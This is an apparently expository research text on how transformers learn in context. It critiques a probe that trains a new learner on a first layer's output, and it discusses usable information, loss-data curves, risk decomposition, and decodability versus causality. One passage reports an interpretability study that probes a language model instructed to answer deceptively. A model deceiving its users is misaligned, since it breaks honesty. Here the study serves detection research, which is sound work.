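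A single linear head can compute the same sum without reweighting anything. If the first layer only reweighted features, the multi-head and single-head models should therefore score about the same after layer 1, and the gap should appear at layer 2. Chen and colleagues do not compare their curves with this prediction. They report results from the preprocessing probe, which trains a new learner on the first layer's output, but not from a linear probe for the products r̂ⱼxⱼ, which would test the hypothesis more directly.

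Later work has come closer to explaining how training could produce this kind of selection, but for an easier problem. In *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification*, Zhang, Meng and Cao (2025) study inputs whose variables are split into D groups, one per token. The label is the sign of a linear function of the variables in one group. They prove that gradient descent from zero initialization trains a one-layer softmax transformer to put almost all its attention on that group. The remaining attention weight shrinks exponentially as D grows.

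In their problem, however, the same group is relevant in every training example, so the transformer can store the group's position in its parameters instead of inferring it from a prompt. The selection is therefore closer to a fixed feature map than to the reweighting of Chen and colleagues, where the relevant features change every time.

In other constructions, the later layers select the relevant features. In *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025), the transformer computes a large, fixed set of general-purpose features, then uses the lasso on the prompt's examples to find a suitable combination of them. It solves the lasso by repeatedly taking a gradient step and shrinking the weights towards zero. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) extends this approach to inputs that are paths, such as time series, using features that summarise the shape of a path. It also proves that if the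 lasso solution misses the optimum by γ, the error bound grows only by an amount of order γ/λ, where λ is the size of the penalty.

Both are proofs of what a transformer can do, like the construction of Chen and colleagues, and neither tests whether trained models reweight features in the first layer. But they show that a transformer could do well on sparse problems without any label-based preprocessing. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows the same with an algorithm that removes small weights at every layer. A low risk on sparse prompts therefore doesn't establish that the selection happens in the first layer.

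## Training a new learner on the first layer's output

If the first layer prepares a prompt's data, a simple learning method should do better on that layer's output than on unprepared data. Chen and colleagues used this idea to test their reweighting hypothesis, with a method they call P-probing. They kept only the first layer of the trained transformer, ran ordinary gradient descent on its output in place of the remaining layers, and measured how well gradient descent learned the task.

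### The procedure

The preprocessing probe uses the sparse task from the previous section, in which four of the 16 features are relevant, and transformers with hidden states of 256 numbers. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Generate 128 inputs and labels from the same weight vector w. Give the transformer 117 of them as labelled examples and the other 11 as queries, with zeros in place of their labels.
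2. Take the queries' hidden states after layer 1, h₁, …, h₁₁.
3. Use the first ten of these states and their true labels as a new training set. Starting from v = 0, run gradient descent on a vector v of 256 weights, so that ⟨v, hₖ⟩ approaches yₖ.
4. Predict the last query's label as ⟨v, h₁₁⟩. The squared error minus σ², averaged over prompts, is the excess risk after that number of steps.

Chen and colleagues average over 1,024 prompts. They try seven step sizes, from 1 down to 10⁻⁶ in factors of ten, and for each model they keep the one with the lowest average excess risk.

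The transformers were trained on prompts with 12 examples and four queries. The probe needs more than four queries, and Chen and colleagues used 117 labelled examples so that the models could handle the extra queries. The transformer never receives the queries' labels, so its hidden states can reflect w only through the labelled examples.

### Results

Chen and colleagues compared models with one, four and eight heads at five noise levels, from σ = 0 to σ = 0.8. Gradient descent converged better and reached a lower excess risk on hidden states from the four- and eight-head models than on those from the single-head models. The plotted runs last about 90 steps. Always predicting zero gives a risk of about 4. The risk axes are labeled from 2.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.5, so the risk stayed above 1.5 for every model unless the plots cut off the lowest part of a curve.

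These averages are fairly imprecise. Without noise, the squared error of a zero prediction has a standard deviation of about 7.5 across prompts. With one test query in each of 1,024 prompts, the standard error is about 0.23. Chen and colleagues give no error bars, but they evaluate all models on the same data, so the differences between models are more reliable than the averages themselves. They also trained separate models for each noise level, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Using each of the 11 queries in turn as the test query would improve the precision without new prompts.

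Chen and colleagues interpret the multi-head models' advantage as evidence for preprocessing because it agrees with the companion test in the previous section, where reweighting the data by hand also lowered the risk of gradient descent. Both tests used the same seven step sizes.

But the tests differ in several ways. In the probe, the transformer uses 117 labels and the new learner uses ten others. In the companion test, the same examples supply both the correlations r̂ⱼ and the training data for gradient descent. The paper does not give the number of examples in this test, but the lowest tick on the noiseless risk axis is 1.0. Both methods would have reached zero risk with 117 noiseless examples, so the number was probably below 16. The companion test also runs for about 9,000 steps, compared with 90 in the probe. Most importantly, the companion test compares reweighted data with raw data,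 while the probe compares multi-head models with single-head models, whose hidden states are not raw data either.

### How this differs from an ordinary linear probe

The linear probes in earlier sections mostly use one matrix for all prompts to test for an intermediate quantity, such as Φ(x). The preprocessing probe instead predicts the task's label, with new weights fitted for every prompt.

Refitting makes a large difference. Since w changes from prompt to prompt, no fixed linear function of the raw input can predict the label better than always guessing zero. A learner that starts afresh in each prompt can do so easily. Ten noiseless labels determine w in ten of its 16 directions, so gradient descent on ten raw inputs brings the excess risk down from 4 to

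4 × (1 − 10/16) = 1.5.

A risk well below 4 therefore doesn't show that the first layer has computed anything.

The amount of data is also very different. Guo and colleagues had about 369 rows for each weight in their probes, while here there are ten rows for 256 weights. If the ten hidden states are linearly independent, gradient descent can fit their labels perfectly, whether or not the states are useful. What matters is how the fit extends to the eleventh query. After one step, its prediction is

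(η/10) Σₖ yₖ⟨hₖ, h₁₁⟩,

where the sum runs over the first ten queries. Later steps also depend on the hidden states only through such products. The learner does well if queries with similar hidden states have similar labels, and the directions in which the states vary most have the greatest influence.

An ordinary probe with plenty of data is not sensitive to the scale of its input features. If a layer made one feature ten times larger, the probe would make the corresponding weight ten times smaller and score the same. Sensitivity to scale is useful for testing the reweighting hypothesis, because reweighting changes only the sizes of the features. But a scale-sensitive probe also responds to differences in scale that have nothing to do with relevance.

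### An early answer would also lower the risk

Chen and colleagues reason that if multi-head models preprocess the data in the first layer, gradient descent should work better on their hidden states. The prediction follows from their hypothesis, but a first layer that had already begun to solve the task would have the same effect, because the new learner could pick up a partial answer from the hidden states and would have little left to learn.

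Suppose that one direction of a query's hidden state holds the sum of its reweighted features. As noted earlier, this sum is the prediction of gradient descent after one step from zero with step size 1:

Σⱼ r̂ⱼxⱼ = Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ yᵢ xⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩.

The sum is therefore already an estimate of the query's label.

Its accuracy is easy to calculate, although Chen and colleagues do not do so. The estimate uses r̂ⱼ as the weight of feature j, where the correct weight is wⱼ. For independent standard normal features and no noise, the average squared error of r̂ⱼ is (‖w‖² + wⱼ²)/n. Adding this up over d = 16 features gives an excess risk of

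(d + 1)‖w‖²/n = (17/117)‖w‖² ≈ 0.15‖w‖².

The variance of a noiseless label is ‖w‖², so the estimate misses only about 15% of the signal. Since ‖w‖² averages 4, the resulting risk is 0.58. Label noise adds 16σ²/117, or only 0.09 at σ = 0.8.

With the 12 examples used in training, the same formula gives an error of 17/12, or 142% of the signal variance, which is worse than always predicting zero. Even with the best possible scaling, the error would still be 59%. The probe's long prompts make an early answer far more accurate than it could have been during training. They also sharpen the reweighting. With 117 noiseless examples, the average r̂ⱼ² is about 30 times as large for relevant features as for irrelevant ones, compared with about four times for 12 examples. A low risk in the probe would therefore not show that the first layer's output is equally useful at the training length.

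Because the queries carry no labels, researchers could avoid the long prompts by running the transformer three times on the same 12 examples, each time with four different queries, and pooling the hidden states. This would give the probe enough queries while keeping each prompt at the training length.

The same ambiguity would be obvious at the last layer. The hidden state there contains the model's finished prediction, so a new learner should do very well on it, but nobody would call that layer preprocessing.

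### Whether an early answer explains the gap between models

A good reply to this objection is that a single linear attention head can compute the one-step estimate exactly, as the gradient-descent construction in the first section shows. If single-head and multi-head models put the same estimate into their hidden states, it should lower the risk equally for both. The gap between them then needs another cause, and reweighting is a candidate because one linear head cannot reweight several features separately.

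But the trained models use softmax attention, with which several heads may simply produce a better estimate, for instance by cancelling the average label, as He and colleagues found. *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression* (Cui, Ren and colleagues, 2024) proves that several heads have an advantage over one, although the loss is of order 1/D for D examples with one head or several. Neither advantage depends on sparsity.

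Removing the average label probably could not account for much of the gap here. In the noiseless task, the average of 117 labels typically has a size of about 0.18, compared with 2 for a single label. With 12 examples, it would be about 0.58. A single head could still perform worse if its useful signal were weak, because the average label would then be large by comparison.

Running the preprocessing probe on two-head models could help show whether the gap comes from separate reweighting of the features or from a better early answer. Two heads are enough to cancel the average label, but reweighting 16 features separately should benefit from more. If two heads closed most of the gap, a better early answer would become the more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues trained two-head models and plotted their prediction errors, but did not include them in the probe.

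### The risk that each explanation predicts

One can also calculate how well the new learner should do if the hidden states contained only one kind of information. For noiseless labels and enough gradient steps, the approximate results are:

| Contents of each query's hidden state | Excess risk of the new learner |
|---|---|
| The raw input | 1.5 |
| The one-step estimate alone | 0.5 |
| The reweighted features r̂ⱼxⱼ | Close to 0 |

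The one-step estimate does slightly better here than the 0.58 calculated above because the learner can rescale it. The reweighted features do best because the 12 irrelevant ones are so small that the learner is mostly fitting four weights, and ten noiseless labels are more than enough for that.

If the plotted risks do all stay above 1.5, none of the trained models comes near the last two rows. This would count equally against the idea that the first layer's output consists mainly of reweighted features and the idea that an accurate early answer dominates the hidden state. A mixture is more plausible, because the layer adds its results to a running sum that already contains the raw input. The reweighted features or the early answer could be present on too small a scale for gradient descent to pick up in 90 steps.

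The comparison with the first row is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. At a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on ten raw inputs should get close to 1.5 within 90 steps. The multi-head models' hidden states may therefore be no easier to learn from than the raw inputs. In that case, the gap would arise because the single-head model's hidden states are harder to learn from than raw inputs.

This could happen if the hidden states of all queries had a large component in common. Gradient descent would then need small steps to remain stable, so it would be slow to learn from the differences between queries. Alternatively, the unfamiliar prompt length may affect single-head models more. Chen and colleagues plot the models' overall prediction errors only up to 25 examples, so there is no direct evidence of how well the complete models work with 117 examples.

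### Controls for this probe

The paper by Chen and colleagues does not include the comparisons below in its main text or appendices. For this probe, the appendices add only the numbers of examples and queries, the reason for choosing those numbers, and the size of the evaluation set. Running these controls would take little compute, since training one of these models takes about two hours on a single graphics card.

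The most important control is to run the same procedure on the raw inputs of the 11 queries, with the same step sizes and prompts. Only a lower risk on the first layer's output would show that the layer had made the task easier to learn. The companion test includes raw data, but it cannot serve as this control because its design is different.

Applying the probe to the first layers of randomly initialized models with one, four and eight heads would show how much of the gap comes from the architecture. The number of heads changes how a random layer mixes the tokens, and this alone might affect gradient descent. If the untrained models differed from each other as much as the trained ones do, training would not explain the gap.

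Differences in the scale of the hidden states need a separate check, because the available step sizes are a factor of ten apart. Gradient descent diverges above a certain step size, which depends on that scale. Even if two models' states differ only by a constant factor, one model's steps could be almost ten times smaller than the other's relative to this limit, so 90 of them would achieve no more than nine or ten of the other's. Chen and colleagues' architecture diagram shows normalisation after each attention and feed-forward block. This probably keeps the overall lengths of the states similar, but it doesn't control how their variation is spread over different directions.

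A finer set of step sizes would remove part of the problem. Researchers could also subtract the average hidden state and rescale the directions so that each varies equally, but they would have to use the same transformation for every prompt. Rescaling each prompt separately would erase the reweighting they are looking for, which consists entirely of differences in scale within a prompt. A fixed transformation would preserve those differences, because the relevant features change from prompt to prompt and no feature is larger than the others on average.

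Shuffling the context labels would test whether the gap depends on them. One would assign the 117 labels to the wrong inputs before running the transformer, but still train the new learner on the ten true query labels. This would make both the reweighting and the early answer useless, but any transformation that ignores the labels would still work. If the gap remained, neither the reweighting nor the early answer could be its main cause. If it disappeared, either could still be responsible.

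A small change to this control would distinguish them. Suppose the true weights of the four relevant features are (1, 1, 1, 1), but a researcher generates the context labels with (1, 1, −1, −1). The one-step estimate is then close to x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, which is uncorrelated with the correct label x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄. Reweighting still picks out the same four features, and the wrong signs do no harm because the new learner can reverse them. If the multi-head models kept their advantage, that would be good evidence that their first layer conveys which features are relevant, not just an estimate of the label.

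The models that Chen and colleagues trained with all 16 features relevant would provide another comparison. In that task, reweighting has no irrelevant features to suppress, but the one-step estimate still misses only 15% of the signal because the formula does not depend on sparsity. A gap of similar size between head counts would suggest that extra heads give a better early answer or some other general benefit. Chen and colleagues report these models' prediction errors, but no results from the preprocessing probe.

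An ordinary linear probe could test for the products r̂ⱼxⱼ directly, using the queries' hidden states after layer 1 as input and one matrix for all prompts. A probe on the raw inputs would explain none of the products' variance, because each r̂ⱼ is positive as often as negative and a fixed linear function cannot change sign with it. If the hidden states contained only the one-step estimate, the probe would explain 1/16 of each product's variance, or about 6%, because the estimate is a sum of 16 uncorrelated products with the same average size. The share would be 50% if each of eight heads added up the products for two features, and 100% with complete reweighting.

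## What lower downstream risk says about a representation

Downstream risk is the expected error of a new learner trained on representations taken from a model. Chen and colleagues compared first layers and found lower downstream risk for multi-head models than for single-head ones. Such a gap can have several causes, some of which depend as much on the learner as on the representation.

### Where an improvement can come from

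Processing cannot add information about the label beyond what the whole prompt holds. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) states this kind of limit as a bound on risk. The best possible decision rule with access only to a representation of an input cannot have lower risk than the lowest attainable from the input itself. This rule can undo any recoding, so a classifier that always picks the wrong one of two classes counts as a perfect representation.

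Real learners are more limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepting an enemy's encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so in Shannon's information theory the encrypted text is as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text. In practice, the plain text is far more useful to a person or a machine.

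Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a family of predictors. It is the amount by which access to the input lowers the smallest expected loss the family can achieve. If the family contains every possible predictor, the result is Shannon's mutual information, which processing cannot increase. For linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is the amount of variance linear regression explains, and processing can increase that.

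A new learner may do better on a layer's output than on the raw data because the layer has computed something the learner cannot, such as nonlinear features for a linear learner. Or the learner may be able to express the right answer on the raw data too, but need fewer examples or training steps to reach it from the layer's output.

In a transformer, the improvement can also come from extra labels that attention brings in from the rest of the prompt. In the noiseless version of the preprocessing probe, least squares on the raw inputs would have no excess risk if it could use the 117 context labels as well as the new learner's ten. Even a very low risk on the first layer's output would therefore be no better than what least squares could achieve with the whole raw prompt.

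### Rescaling affects some learners and not others

Suppose a layer replaces each input x with Mx, where M is an invertible matrix. A linear learner with weights v then predicts ⟨v, Mx⟩, which equals ⟨w, x⟩ for w = Mᵀv. A linear learner can therefore make exactly the same predictions from Mx as from x. If there are as many linearly independent examples as features, only one linear function has the smallest squared error, so least squares finds the same function from x or Mx, with or without noise.

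Ridge regression and gradient descent behave differently. The ridge penalty on v, written in terms of w, is

‖v‖² = wᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹w.

If g is the gradient with respect to w, a gradient step on v changes w by −ηMᵀMg instead of −ηg. A rotation has MᵀM = I, so it affects neither ridge regression nor gradient descent. But if M multiplies each feature j by cⱼ, ridge regression penalises wⱼ²/cⱼ², and gradient descent learns wⱼ with a step size of ηcⱼ². Chen and colleagues' reweighting sets cⱼ = r̂ⱼ.

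For example, the weights (2, 1) perfectly fit the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with labels 3, 1, −1 and −3. These may be the true weights, or the true weights may be (2, 0), with noise of 1, −1, 1 and −1 that happens to match the second feature. The table shows what several learners do with the raw features and with the second feature halved. The weights in the table are for the original features, and gradient descent uses η = 0.5. The risks are for uncorrelated test features with variance 1.

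| Learner | Features | Weights learned | Excess risk if w* = (2, 0) | Excess risk if w* = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Either | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | Raw | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | Second halved | (1.6, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gradient descent, 3 steps | Raw | (1.75, 0.88) | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Gradient descent, 3 steps | Second halved | (1.75, 0.33) | 0.17 | 0.51 |
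| Gradient descent, 50 steps | Either | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |

After three steps, halving the second feature cuts the risk by almost 80% if that feature is irrelevant, but multiplies the risk by more than six if the feature matters. After 50 steps, halving the feature makes practically no difference to the risk.

Halving a feature works like a prior belief that its weight tends to be small. Akyürek and colleagues' result about ridge regression, from the first section, implies that a single penalty is best when all the weights have the same variance. On rescaled features, a single penalty is best when the standard deviation of wⱼ is proportional to cⱼ. Halving therefore helps the learner only to the extent that the feature's weight does tend to be small.

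The risk also depends on the step size. If a layer halves both features, three steps with η = 0.5 reach only (0.66, 0.33), and the risk for w* = (2, 1) rises from 0.08 to 2.24. With η = 2, the learner makes the same predictions as on the raw features. A comparison at one fixed step size would make this harmless change look seriously damaging.

Chen and colleagues allow for this in their theory by tuning the step size η separately for raw and reweighted features. Their risk bounds assume a particular total step size, ηt, where t is the number of steps. For independent features, s relevant weights of ±1/√s and many examples, this total is about √(sd) times larger for the reweighted features, where d is the number of features. With s = 4 and d = 16, it is about eight times larger, so the same η and t could not give the assumed total for both representations.

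When there are fewer examples than features, as in the preprocessing probe, many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the scale of the features determines which one gradient descent reaches. Scale therefore affects the result no matter how long training lasts. Whether a representation gives lower risk in such a test always depends on the learner, its step size and its stopping time.

### One probe for all prompts, or a new learner for each

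The correlations r̂ⱼ are constant within a prompt, so reweighting is a fixed linear map and the algebra above applies. They vary across prompts, so no single matrix can turn x into the products r̂ⱼxⱼ for every prompt. A probe fitted on pooled prompts and a learner refitted within each prompt can therefore give very different results on the same hidden states.

In the noiseless sparse task with 117 context examples, a pooled linear probe explains none of the label's variance from the raw inputs and about 87% from the reweighted features. But refitting least squares in each prompt, using 16 independent labeled queries, gives perfect predictions from either version, so the reweighting has no benefit by that measure.

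The opposite can also happen. If a layer applied a different random rotation to the inputs in every prompt, a pooled probe could not recover x at all. Ridge regression or gradient descent, refitted within each prompt, would still make exactly the same predictions as on the unrotated inputs.

A pooled probe tests whether a layer stores a quantity in the same way in every prompt, while a refitted learner tests how easily one can learn a single task from the layer's output. Either property could matter for the later layers, because their parameters are the same for every prompt but their attention heads compare tokens within a prompt.

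### How the ranking changes with the amount of data

Usable information is defined by the best predictor in a family, not one fitted to a limited number of examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, add the amount of data to the comparison of representations. They train a learner on a representation with n examples and plot its expected loss against n to get what they call the loss-data curve.

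Several common measures each summarise part of this curve. Validation loss is its height at one sample size. Minimum description length is the area under the curve up to that size. It is the length of a code for the labels, based on the predictions of a learner that improves as it receives more labels. Mutual information corresponds to the height that the curve approaches when a sufficiently flexible learner has unlimited data.

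Whitney and colleagues use a parity problem to show how the ranking of two representations can reverse as the amount of data grows. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain fixed positions are 1. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit, the label flipped with probability α. A learner that copies the noisy bit is right with probability 1 − α, however much data it has. A learner with the raw strings makes no mistakes once it has d linearly independent examples, because it can then work out the relevant positions by Gaussian elimination.

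With random strings, d = 20 and α = 0.1, the noisy bit gives 90% accuracy at every sample size. The raw string gives about 50% after ten examples and more than 99.9% after 30. Whether the raw string overtakes the noisy bit also depends on the learner. If at least two positions matter, logistic regression on the raw bits would do no better than chance even with unlimited data, so the noisy bit would always be better.

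First layers could differ in the same way. Suppose one layer outputs only the one-step estimate of each query's label, based on 117 noiseless examples, while another outputs the raw input. With m new labels, least squares on the raw inputs has an excess risk of 4(1 − m/16), which reaches zero at m = 16. The risk for the one-step estimate levels off at about 0.45. The estimate is therefore better with up to about 13 new labels, and the raw input is better with 15 or more. The preprocessing probe uses ten new labels, so it favours a layer that has already begun to solve the task.

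Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that start from a target loss ε instead of a sample size. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the expected loss is at most ε. In the example above, the raw input needs 12 labels to reach a risk of 1 and 15 to reach 0.25, while the one-step estimate never reaches 0.25. Surplus description length is the area between the curve and the target,

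Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss after i examples. It counts how far the learner was from the target along the way, as well as how long it took.

In their first experiment, Whitney and colleagues trained small MLPs to recognise handwritten digits from three representations:

| Representation | Loss with 60 images | Loss with 31,936 images | Images needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
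| Last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Eight numbers from an autoencoder trained on the digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

The autoencoder's representation had the lowest loss with 60 images and the highest with 31,936. With 60 images, the new measures do not rank the representations. They show only that every representation needs more data to reach the target.

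The same happened with the layers of ELMo, the language model that Hewitt and Liang probed for parts of speech. Layer 0, the lowest layer, had the shortest description length with 461 examples, but layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838. Layer 1 reached a loss of 0.1 after about 238,000 examples, layer 2 needed about twice as many, and layer 0 never reached that loss. Comparing early and later layers at a single sample size can therefore rank them wrongly, even with a fixed learner.

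Some later measures drop the shared target. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that measuring surplus description length relative to the optimal loss requires knowing that loss and having practically unlimited data. They subtract the final model's own test loss instead. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, similarly use the area above the final loss as a rough measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

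These areas are easier to compute, but a small area does not mean the representation is good. The curve is flat and the area is near zero both when a representation makes the task trivial and when the learner can learn nothing from it. Donoway and colleagues show that random labels also give a value near zero. Ranking representations requires using the same target for all of them, and the version with a chosen ε does this without requiring the optimal loss.

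### Splitting the risk into four parts

A loss-data curve shows at what sample sizes one representation is better, but it leaves the cause open. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split the risk of a probe into four parts. They study vision models in which an encoder, trained without labels, turns images into representations, and a linear probe then learns to classify them. They start with an ideal case and add one restriction at a time. Each part is the resulting increase in risk:

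1. **Approximation error** is the lowest risk that any encoder of the given architecture could achieve with a linear probe.
2. **Usability error** is the increase from using the encoder that the training method would produce with unlimited data, instead of the best one. The probe still has unlimited labelled data.
3. **Probe generalisation error** is the increase from training the probe on a limited number of labels.
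4. **Encoder generalisation error** is the increase from training the encoder on a limited number of images.

Training new encoders would take a lot of compute, so Dubois and colleagues estimate the last three parts from a single encoder by changing the data on which they fit and test the probe. For example, they use the probe's error on its own training data to estimate its error with unlimited data. This estimate tends to be too low because a probe can overfit.

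They applied the method to 169 models. Usability error was the largest part in the early models and fell steadily between 2016 and 2019. After that, probe generalisation error was the largest. Approximation error was negligible, and encoder generalisation error stayed small.

Models with low usability error often had high probe generalisation error. SwAV reached 76% accuracy with all the labels and 37% with three labelled images per class, while MSN reached 74% and 63%. The size of the representation contributed to this trade-off. When Dubois and colleagues cut one model's representation from 1,536 numbers to 384, its accuracy with three images per class rose from 49.6% to 57.9%, while its accuracy with all the labels fell only from 77.3% to 77.0%. They stress that the trade-off does not always hold. For example, larger encoders improved usability without making generalisation worse.

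The same split helps to explain a difference between two first layers. The approximate risks from the previous section, for three possible outputs in the noiseless sparse task, divide as follows:

| Contents of each query's hidden state | Risk with unlimited new labels | Increase with only ten |
|---|---|---|
| The raw input | 0 | 1.5 |
| The one-step estimate alone | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The reweighted features | 0 | Close to 0 |

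The one-step estimate and the reweighted features both lower the total risk by reducing the generalisation error. Only the estimate has a usability error, because it discards information the learner would need for perfect predictions. This usability error would show up in a test with many new labels but not in one with only ten.

Approximation error is unlikely to matter in this comparison. The label is a linear function of the input, so any first layer that can pass the input on allows a perfect linear prediction. Encoder generalisation error should also be small, because Chen and colleagues trained each model for 320,000 steps with 64 prompts per step. Differences in downstream risk should therefore come mainly from usability and probe generalisation.

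The four parts do not separate two further sources of error in the preprocessing probe. First, its prompts are much longer than the training prompts, but the estimates of Dubois and colleagues require the probe's training data to come from the encoder's training data. Second, its gradient descent may stop before finding the best fit, but the four-part split assumes a probe that finds the best predictor when it has unlimited data.

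### What to report

Whitney and colleagues recommend that benchmarks fix the task, the target loss and the learning algorithm. Since the choice of algorithm can affect the result, they also suggest combining several. For first layers, a study should report the following:

- **The full curve over sample size.** It should run from a few new labels to well beyond the number of features, so past 16 in the sparse task. If the gap between two layers closes, the better one mainly saved labels. If it remains at large sample sizes with a fully trained learner, the worse layer's output lacks something that a linear learner needs.
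- **The full curve over training steps.** Each representation needs its own step size, chosen on separate prompts. With enough labels, a gap that disappears as training continues comes from the relative scale of the features.
- **Several learners.** Least squares ignores invertible linear changes once there are enough examples, while ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent respond to them. Agreement between the three would be better evidence of easier access than a result from gradient descent alone.
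- **A stated error target.** The study should fix it before the comparison and give the number of labels that each layer needs to reach it, or a lower bound if the data run out. In the sparse task, a target of 0.4, or 10% of the signal variance, would be strict enough to exclude a layer that supplies only the one-step estimate.

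## Why a readable representation need not be the model's mechanism

Showing that a transformer preprocesses its data and then learns from the result takes more than a low probing error or a low downstream risk. The later layers must use the information in the early layer's output, and the evidence must rule out other algorithms that would leave the same traces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of the information present in neural networks, but stress that researchers must think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence.

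### States that are decodable but inert, and the reverse

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's answer. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten squares and rectangles, which it did without error on test images. Such a model cuts an image into patches, gives each patch a token, and computes its answer from one extra token, called CLS. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens. They also copied a token's hidden state from one image into another at the same layer to see whether the model's answer changed.

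| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Count weakly decodable, but copying changes the answer | Count over 90% decodable, but copying has no effect |
| CLS | Count over 90% decodable, but copying has no effect | Copying changes the answer |

In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied the state of an object's patches from an image with two objects to the same object's patches in an image where it was alone. Surprisingly, the model's answer rose from 1 to 2, although the image still contained only one object. The signal was crude, because copying a rectangle's state from an image with three objects raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

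Two details weaken the contrast. The probes were trained on only 750 images, while each state has 768 numbers, so their low accuracy in the middle layers may partly reflect a lack of data. After the last layer, copying an object's state can't affect the answer, because the model reads the answer from the CLS token.

A similar mismatch can exist within a single probe direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. Their probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden state after layer 20 changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction as a whole affected those answers.

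To find out which parts of it mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of its 16,384 learned components. They ranked the components by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 in each ranking had only 12 components in common. Over five random seeds, removing 23 components that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of answers. Removing 23 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%. In the main run, the probe-only components shifted the probe's output about five times as much as the shared ones did.

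Tiwari and colleagues chose the components on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared components changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only components changed 8.5%, a moderate difference. Much of the problem came from ranking components by alignment alone, which ignores how active they are. The 16 components chosen for both alignment and activity changed 17.6% of answers, while the 16 best-aligned components changed 6.1%. A probe's largest weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, even when the probe's direction matters.

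The gap also varies between models. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that encode which category a concept belongs to, such as the country of a city. They measured how often these directions identified the right category. They also measured how often the model came to prefer a new category after they subtracted the old direction and added the new one at every layer. Averaged over their five subject areas, the results were:

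| Model | Decoding accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Decoding works slightly better in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering works much less well. For living organisms, Qwen3 14B scores 0.80 on decoding and 0.12 on steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map that Sakata and colleagues fitted on one subject area could often decode categories in another, but steering with it was far less successful there. Weak steering does not prove that a model doesn't use the information, since it may use it along other directions. But these results do show that decoding accuracy could not have predicted the effect of steering.

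### How leftover and correlated information arises

A hidden state with two entries can produce both kinds of mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Suppose the first entry is z + a, where z and a are independent and have equal variance, and the model outputs this entry. The second entry is a copy of z from an earlier layer, and no later layer uses this copy. A linear probe for z will put all its weight on the second entry and make no errors, but deleting that entry doesn't change the output. The first entry accounts for only half the variance of z, yet any change to it changes the output by the same amount.

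Leftover copies like this are normal in a transformer, because information stays in the hidden state until some layer removes it. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that this explains what they found for object tokens in the final layer, because attention has already moved the count to CLS and no later step uses the information left in those tokens. In the middle layers, CLS already holds a fairly good count, but attention is still writing to it, so later layers may overwrite a state copied into it.

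Other quantities are decodable only because they correlate with something the model uses. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring. The exact next state is e^{AΔt} times the current one, where A is a 2 × 2 matrix that describes the spring and Δt is the time step. Two approximate methods use AΔt or its powers instead. Linear probes decoded the quantities used in all three methods, with R² of up to 0.84 for e^{AΔt} and 0.66 and 0.67 for the others. Kantamneni and colleagues also made artificial hidden states from e^{AΔt} alone. Probes for the other two quantities scored about as well on these as on the real hidden states, so probes would find all three quantities even in a model that used only the exact method.

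The reweighted features r̂ⱼxⱼ could be a by-product in the same way. A first layer that estimates the label from the correlations r̂ⱼ may leave some of the individual products in the hidden state, even if later layers use only their sum.

### A rival account of sparse regression

Even if the later layers do use what the first layer provides, they may not run gradient descent on reweighted features. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can solve the same kind of sparse problem by another method, which applies this update in every layer:

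w ← S_θ(w − M Xᵀ(Xw − y)/(2n + 1)).

Here M is a matrix and θ a threshold. Both are parameters of the layer, so they are the same for every prompt. The function S_θ, called soft-thresholding, moves each weight towards zero by θ and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that:

S_θ(u) = max(0, u − θ) − max(0, −u − θ).

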